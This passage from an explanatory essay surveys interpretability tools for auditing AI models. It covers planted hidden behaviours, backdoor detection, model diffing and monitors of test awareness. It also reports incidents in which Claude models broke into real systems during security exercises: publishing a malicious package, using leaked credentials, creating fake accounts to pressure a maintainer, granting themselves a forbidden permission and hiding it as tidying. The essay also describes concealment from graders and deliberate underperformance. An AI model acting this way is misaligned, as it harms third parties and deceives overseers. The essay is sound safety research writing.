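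Some of the names would interest an auditor. One feature combined a collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and another combined fluid in the lungs with a cardiac device. Patients often get tubes because a doctor has already found the disease, so a classifier that relied on such a feature might miss the disease in untreated patients. Renzulli and colleagues did not test whether any diagnosis depended on these features, and no clinician checked the names.

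In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) went further by changing a feature to see what happened. They had found that medical models often contradict themselves when someone rewords a question. For example, a model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", even though the questions mean the same thing. Across nine models, rewording changed between 3% and 37% of answers.

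A model can also be consistent for a bad reason. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma changed its answers about half as often as the 4-billion-parameter version on one set of questions. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one, so some of its consistency probably came from ignoring the image.

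To find out why the smaller model changed its answers, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a broad dictionary that Google had trained on a general Gemma model. They collected 158 clear cases in which rewording had reversed the answer and looked for features whose activation changed between the two versions. Feature 3818 stood out because it was highly active on formal questions, such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" (312), and barely active on casual ones, such as "Big heart?" (23). It didn't simply detect a word, since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" scored 342 and "Any evidence of X here?" scored 68. When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

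Reversing the feature's change moved the model's preference between yes and no an average of 45% of the way back, and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. The researchers then turned the feature off for every question and compared this with rewriting every question in one fixed form.

| Change | Answers that changed with rewording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
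| Feature 3818 turned off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Fixed wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Turning off a random feature, as a control, had no effect. Turning off feature 3818 reduced reversals by 31% on the American data that had supplied the 158 cases and by 20% on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. But with the feature off, the model always answers yes more readily, and Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure whether false alarms increased. Rewriting the question achieved about two thirds of the benefit without access to the model's internals.

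This result slightly weakens the case for domain dictionaries, because a broad dictionary found a useful feature in a medical model. But that feature concerned question style, which a broad collection of text would cover well. The broad dictionary might not have found a feature for a specific disease. The researchers also started with a known fault and pairs of questions that showed it, much as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had pairs of X-rays for their marker swaps.

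### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionaries help more than simpler methods with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from its training data.

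The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The alternative used only a few features from a dictionary. The linear probe worked surprisingly well, and the dictionary-based classifier did worse. The team had expected the dictionary-based classifier to generalize better, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have fewer chances to pick up a spurious one. The dictionary lacked something the linear probe could find, perhaps because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept, or because the dictionary failed to learn that concept.

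The dictionary did help with one task that matters for auditing, which was finding spurious correlations in the dataset. The team quickly noticed them from the features the sparse classifier chose, and removed them. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the correlations by other means with more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports this view, because it found that simple methods were about as good as dictionaries at identifying spurious correlations. It also notes that earlier successes each came from a detailed study of a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

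The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority. It based the decision on more than one experiment, citing other groups' disappointing attempts to use dictionaries to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. The team argued that if dictionaries were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the harmful-intent experiment was a poor test of dictionaries. Even a perfect dictionary might not make a sparse classifier generalize better, because the task may not depend on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person read the features and delete those that should be irrelevant. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender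 features without any data in which gender and occupation were unrelated. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put it into making the data instead. Auditors of an X-ray classifier usually can make the data, as the marker swaps showed. Marks's harder example is a model that may be giving either the answer it thinks is correct or the answer it thinks its user believes. When the two answers agree, the model's output doesn't reveal which one it is giving,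 and an auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't easily construct a question where they differ.

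## Tests on language models with planted behaviours

Marks's example is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which of the two answers it is giving. Researchers can instead train a hidden behaviour into a language model, much as Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, and then score auditors on whether they find it. Researchers often call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice.

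### Planting a behaviour

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of examples to make 56 models.

Transcript training teaches a model a behaviour through demonstrations. To plant flattery, for instance, the researchers had another language model play an assistant that flatters every user, and collected 3,000 of its conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model being trained would otherwise behave normally, and trained it to produce the assistant's side of all 6,000.

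Document training describes a behaviour to the model without demonstrating it. The researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4, an AI system made by the company Nexus Research, flattered its users. After training on these documents, the model also flattered users when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

The other planted behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some appear in almost every answer, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

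### The auditing game of 2025

Marks and many colleagues had already tried this on human auditors. In 2025 they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate another model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model might therefore add chocolate to a fish soup.

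Three of the four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting the active features. This is encouraging because the teams did not know the answer. But it was only one model, and its 52 habits shared a theme that could show up in many features at once. In later tests, dictionaries like these gave little benefit on the AuditBench models, and Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from them in much smaller models.

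In a second, harder game in 2025, the auditors received five models and had to work out which were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Two were underperforming and three were harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Games like these are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Comparing 13 sets of tools would take many more auditors than anyone is likely to find.

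### An automated auditor with thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They planted each of 14 behaviours in both ways and, as in the first game, trained the models not to reveal their behaviour when asked. This training had a mild and a strict version, so AuditBench has 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

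The main results come from models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also made versions from Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 14B. Both are open models, and neither is a frontier model.

The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing and change the instructions given to that model. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), the agent had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

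Three of the black-box tools change the way the agent prompts the model:

- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.

The researchers also made a "scaffolded" version of each, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them all. These are the overall success rates that the paper gives for individual tools:

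| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with mild training and 82.6% on those with strict training. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 probably tends to write more of them when given raw text to continue, so the tool may have recovered the training data as much as it observed the behaviour.

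The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text. The logit lens shows which words score highest partway through the model's layers. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first model's activations.

On document-trained models with the mild training, the easiest targets, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the white-box tools. On transcript-trained models with the mild training, it stayed at about 34%. With the strict training, the white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. Transcript-trained models with the strict training were the hardest for every kind of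 tool: nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

These success rates would be harder to achieve when auditing a real model, because the agent knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the tests couldn't measure how often the agent would have reported one in a normal model. The second 2025 game used decoys to test this.

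### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate.

Part of the reason is that the agent didn't use its tools much. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often started the answer with words the model would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions helped largely because they did this work automatically.

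Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. The Petri summaries also distracted it. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. However, the summaries helped with the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the number of correct identifications from 17 to 41.

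Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One planted behaviour was to hard-code the answers to tests, so that programs appeared to solve impossible problems. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A feature for programming competitions is not obviously wrong in a model that writes programs, whereas radiologists could see at once that a laterality marker has nothing to do with COVID-19.

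The sparse autoencoder was more useful on a model that argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs on the document-trained version with mild training. It succeeded in eight when the autoencoder gave it features for AI governance and criticism of governments to follow up. Three other tools worked better. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

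No white-box tool helped with the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different companies and saw that the praise differed. With mild training, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

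A more capable agent might use the same tools better, and newer tools may also help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a trained add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, and reports better results with it on AuditBench than with any earlier black-box or white-box method.

### Subtracting the activations before and after training

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions to see what the training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the subject of narrow training can often be read from the difference between the two models' activations, even on unrelated text.

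They ran both copies on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token j, they calculated

δⱼ = average over the samples of (activations after training − activations before training)

Suppose the layer has two activations, and someone has fine-tuned the model on documents about cake. On a text about football, fine-tuning changes the activations from (5.0, 0.1) to (5.1, 1.1), a difference of (0.1, 1.0). On a text about tax, it changes them from (−3.0, 0.2) to (−3.1, 1.2), a difference of (−0.1, 1.0). The average difference is (0, 1.0). Averaging cancels the changes that depend on the text's subject and leaves the change that occurs whatever the text is about.

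The researchers can find out what this change means by converting it into words, which for a model trained on false claims about baking might include "culinary" and "baking". They can also add a multiple of the change to the activations while the model writes. When they did this to the baking model and asked it for a joke, it produced something like the title of a baking manual.

The study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from documents, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had learned, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a score of 2 meant the agent had found the general subject, such as baking, and higher scores required specific claims, such as the oven temperature.

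| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions to both copies | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions to both copies | 39% | 1% |

The auditor doesn't need the copy from immediately before the fine-tuning. The agent did about as well on false facts with a copy from before chat training, although the difference between the two models then included the effects of chat training too. The narrow fine-tuning had left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training.

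### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its error by always predicting text about cake, and the data contains no articles about other subjects, such as football, where that would increase its error.

To test this, they replaced the part of three small models' activations that lay along the difference with its values from before fine-tuning. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the difference came from overfitting. The third became slightly worse on web text, but unrelated replacements affected it about as much.

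The researchers then added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents to the 40,000 training documents about the false facts. Adding just 4,000 greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less thoroughly, which may explain part of the decline.

When the researchers applied their method to models before and after ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of the training's content. They found more in models adapted to a whole professional field, but less than in models trained on narrow data. The method therefore works largely because the training data is narrow, even though the models are general. An auditor could use it to check whether someone has fine-tuned an open model on a single topic, but it would probably reveal far less about a fault that developed during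 months of training on broad data.

This may also help explain why the document-trained models in AuditBench were easier to audit. All their documents described the planted behaviour, while half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations. It can't be the whole explanation, because Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect from adding unrelated data. They compared models trained with and without an equal amount of it, adjusting the training so that both showed the behaviour about equally often. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding the unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four.

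### Comparing output scores

Kocher and colleagues compare the two copies' outputs instead of their activations. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each position in a text, the method calculates

change in a token's score = score after training − score before training

and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often, typically across 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts.

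This can find changes that ordinary output would not show. If the score for "chocolate" rises by 3 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of the model choosing it increase about 20-fold. But if the odds started at one in a million, they are still only 20 in a million, and an auditor who only read the model's answers would almost certainly miss the change.

The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, and it helped an agent more. The auditor needs the full list of output scores and the earlier copy of the model, but not access to its internals.

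Kocher and colleagues also tried it on an open reconstruction of the model from the first 2025 game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The tokens that rose most often included several forms of "AI", along with "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate", "aluminum" and "atomic". At least a third of the 52 false claims had a related token. When they used Spanish or multilingual texts, colour names appeared, which matched a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word.

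These results would give an auditor a useful start, but they fall short of an audit because the researchers already had the list of claims when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" and "aluminum" would have to work out that both concerned the supposed preferences of reward models.

Comparing two models may not always require a specialized method. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually identified more abstract differences in behaviour.

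### Comparing the weights

An auditor with both copies can also subtract the weights themselves, without running any text through the models. Each layer has large tables of weights, and the change in a table, ΔW, can be split into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one direction in the activations, v, and adds another, u, in response. The number σ is the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first. If a change has only two parts, with strengths of 3 and 0.2, the first makes up 3² / (3² + 0.2²), or 99.6%, of the total squared change, so an auditor might reasonably start there.

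*Watch the Weights* (2025) used these directions to detect backdoors, or hidden triggers, and did so perfectly in five backdoored language models. When the method used the finished models' weights without subtracting the earlier weights, detection remained perfect for two of the models but was no better than chance for one. The method's success therefore depended partly on having the earlier weights.

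*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 study, keeps only the strongest part of the change in each table of weights. On AuditBench, this worked much better on document-trained models than earlier methods did, but hardly better than the baseline on transcript-trained models. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, an account of the method, gives success rates of 85–98% for the document-trained models and 18–38% for the transcript-trained ones.

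The way Sheshadri's team trained the models may have made this easier. They trained small add-ons called adapters rather than adjusting every weight freely, and the adapter that planted each behaviour could change a table of weights in at most 64 independent directions. Months of ordinary training are unlikely to leave such a compact change. But the transcript-trained models had adapters of the same size, so compactness alone was not enough.

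A readable change in the weights also may not cause the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger could be read from certain weights. When the researchers restored all of those weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Someone who found the trigger this way would know that the model had a backdoor, but not which part of the model to repair.

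### Do planted behaviours resemble natural faults?

If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, all these success rates are too high. The way the models leak their training data is some evidence that they are easier to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 texts written by document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen. The prompts didn't mention PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the texts referred to it or to Nexus. For example, the flattery model's answer to a question about what had inspired a book's author was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise. In a sample of 300 such references, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

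Arcadia Alignment also found that the models with planted behaviours followed instructions less well than the originals and had less consistent preferences. An AuditBench researcher replied that part of the damage was specific to the Qwen versions, which the team had trained without written reasoning and had hardly used. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for general damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too noticeable for a difficult auditing test.

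Researchers haven't usually checked for such damage. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists what earlier studies measured, and most reported little beyond how often the model showed the target behaviour. For the first 2025 game, the paper lists no measurement of whether the model kept its general chat ability.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of the training method directly. They planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military conversations. For each habit, they used seven training methods and tried to make the resulting models show it equally often. They excluded some of the submarine models trained on documents because the habit was too easy to guess from their ordinary output.

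The most realistic method altered the data from a stage of the model's original training, so the model learned the habit alongside everything else in that stage. Models trained this way were often among the hardest to interpret. Another method trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the habit. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on these indirectly trained ones. The researchers suggest that the indirectly trained models did not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

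No interpretability method performed consistently across the training methods. A habit that was easy to read in one model could be hard to read in another that showed it just as often, and the order of difficulty changed with the habit and the base model. The models were very small and the habits trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. But the results are a good reason to distrust any success rate based on a single way of planting behaviours.

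The best evidence that results can carry over comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method relies on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, adjusting only a small random share of the trainable weights, and compare the result with training all of them:

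recovered behaviour = score with a share of the weights trained / score with all of them trained

The first tests used five pairs of models, in which one model had a hidden, planted behaviour and the other did not. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to tell them apart, but training 5% of the weights worked, because the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster in every pair. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3 14B, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but not the same. The researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly, so these were not the hardest cases.

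The next tests covered behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, the model recovered 64% of the false claims about code and neither of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, from two models that don't.

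The method worked on natural faults, although again not in frontier models. It also doesn't require a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, since the auditor can compare several behaviours in the same model. But the auditor has to think of the behaviour before writing examples of it, and the researchers already knew about both natural faults. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit.

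## Audits of released frontier models

When a developer audits a frontier model before release, nobody has planted a fault in it, so the auditors can't check their findings against a known answer. They have to support each finding with a second method, or with an experiment that changes something and measures the effect. Most public information about these audits comes from system cards (the reports developers publish with their models) and from companies' investigations of incidents. Anthropic seems to have published more white-box results of this kind than any other developer.

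### Good behaviour that depends on recognizing the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did better than earlier Claude models in tests that tempt a model to deceive or harm people. It also remarked fairly often that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's auditors wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on the model noticing that it was being tested.

According to the system card for Sonnet 4.5, auditors looked for directions in the model's activations that separated obvious tests from realistic situations. They also looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity in obvious tests had increased over training, and some of these seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When the auditors suppressed these representations and reran the tests, misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, became more common in some of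 the tests. They used random features as a control.

This is much like the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit, except that the auditors made the change inside the model, so it is harder to know exactly what they changed. A model that no longer represents content as fake may also be less wary of a fraudulent email, and could behave worse for that reason. Still, the experiment showed the direction and rough size of the effect of test awareness, which a count of suspicious transcripts can't do. Google DeepMind recommends this approach because more realistic tests will probably stop working as models learn to recognize them as tests.

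For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead had a judge score white-box evidence from its audit transcripts. Test awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 according to cheema. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model behaved much better because it suspected a test, and others in which it merely skipped a step that seemed pointless. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the same situations would help to separate them.

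### A cover-up described as tidying

In an earlier audit, Anthropic's researchers checked whether a model's innocent explanation for its behaviour was true. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had injected code into a file to give itself permission to make an edit it wasn't allowed to make. It then removed the code and described the removal as harmless tidying. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the researchers found active features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment". A second tool, which turns activations into text, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the removal.

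The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions a training episode in which the model worked out how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this reasoning in its scratchpad. Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

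The two tools agreed about the file, but both read the model's activations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent experiment would be. Readers would also hardly need a concealment feature to worry about a model that granted itself a forbidden permission and then deleted the evidence. The tools are more valuable in the training episode, where there was nothing in the scratchpad to read.

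### Turning activations into sentences

The tool that described the cleanup, an activation verbalizer, is one half of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a few features, which someone then has to name. An NLA rewrites them as English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives a set of activations, h, in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of four or five short fragments.
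2. The reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

This error doesn't measure whether the description is readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Anthropic's researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each set of activations. They also penalized it for departing too far from the style of those summaries. The resulting NLAs for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, explained about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Each NLA reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

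Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activations, not that it correctly explains what they do. Suppose a model's activations are close to (4, 0) in tests and (0, 4) in ordinary conversations, and that nearly all the tests involve an invented company. The descriptions "the model believes this is a test" and "the text mentions an invented company" would both lead the reconstructor to output (4, 0). They would therefore earn the same reward, even though an auditor would draw very different conclusions from them.

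The original research on NLAs included checks beyond reconstruction. When the model was writing a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description of its activations included a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the planned word in the description to "mouse", reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The NLA described the model as using a cached answer, and attribution graphs supported this.

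The most useful case for an auditor involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that treated some English-speaking users as if they were Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a Russian user although the prompt did not. This led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses. Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers could confirm it by looking at the data.

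Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection between the activations and the output, but they object to words like "belief". To study evaluation awareness, the researchers compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and made prompts more realistic. The NLA's measure changed as expected each time, but it would have changed in the same way if the activations represented the artificial style of the prompts instead.

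I think Šekrst and Geld are right about what reconstruction can establish, and their objection matters most where an NLA's description is the only evidence. It matters less when the description leads someone to a file of faulty training data. Anthropic itself advises looking for recurring themes and corroborating them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will instead treat a description as the model's testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

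### What Mythos 5 knew when it attacked real systems

Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

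In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. If it believed this, the faulty setup deserves much of the blame. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

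The fuller investigation first examined the tool outputs the model had seen during the incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each output by itself, judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. In the middle of the task, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

The investigators then edited the transcript and ran the model again from the edited point, a method they call resampling. Just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when they added a line stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload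 the package in 22% of runs.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. The table shows how often the model acted against the real company after each edit.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
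| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real, so the first edit made almost no difference. Its behavior depended on whether it judged that it had permission. The record of the company's age is also a control, showing that adding text to the transcript doesn't by itself stop the attack. With the banner, most of the remaining attempts only read pages or data.

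The white-box evidence was less clear. The investigators used NLAs and the T-lens, which measures how closely a set of activations resembles the average activations just before a given word. They looked for signs that the models had unstated doubts or were inventing reasons to continue.

| Model and passages | Internal sign | Frequency | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, sentences calling the environment simulated | Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" (T-lens) | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
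| Mythos 5, actions whose reasoning mentions a simulation | "This is real" (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions | |
| Mythos 5, answers saying it was doing no harm | Rationalizing (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers | |
| Internal research model, answers saying it would spare real targets, then continuing | Rationalizing (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable sign in answers where it stopped |

Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own and says they weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, but even that may overstate the evidence. The 44 actions would be stronger evidence if the NLA rarely produced "this is real" in an exercise that really was simulated. The signs of rationalizing may also be innocent. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.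 This seems quite likely, because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries of text.

The investigators say they trust the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They are less sure about resampling and interpretability. I would put more weight on resampling than they do, at least for finding what caused an action, because it doesn't depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly. But a resampled run that starts in the middle of a transcript already contains the model's earlier bad behaviour, which the model may simply continue. In one test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

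Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training. Its pre-release audits, which included interpretability, had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had already reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking rules. But the audits lacked a test that combined a cybersecurity exercise, mixed signs of realism, and a task with no solution inside the permitted limits. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

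### Two investigations of one incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In this case, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

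The institute and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on the same day in October 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

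Anthropic had encountered the same problem in its earlier investigation. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their actions may not show that they would cause harm in a real one. Suppressing the models' awareness of the test, as the auditors of Sonnet 4.5 did, might help settle the disagreement.

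### Two laboratories change their priorities

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable parts and describing how the parts work together. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku came out of that programme. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now focuses on monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

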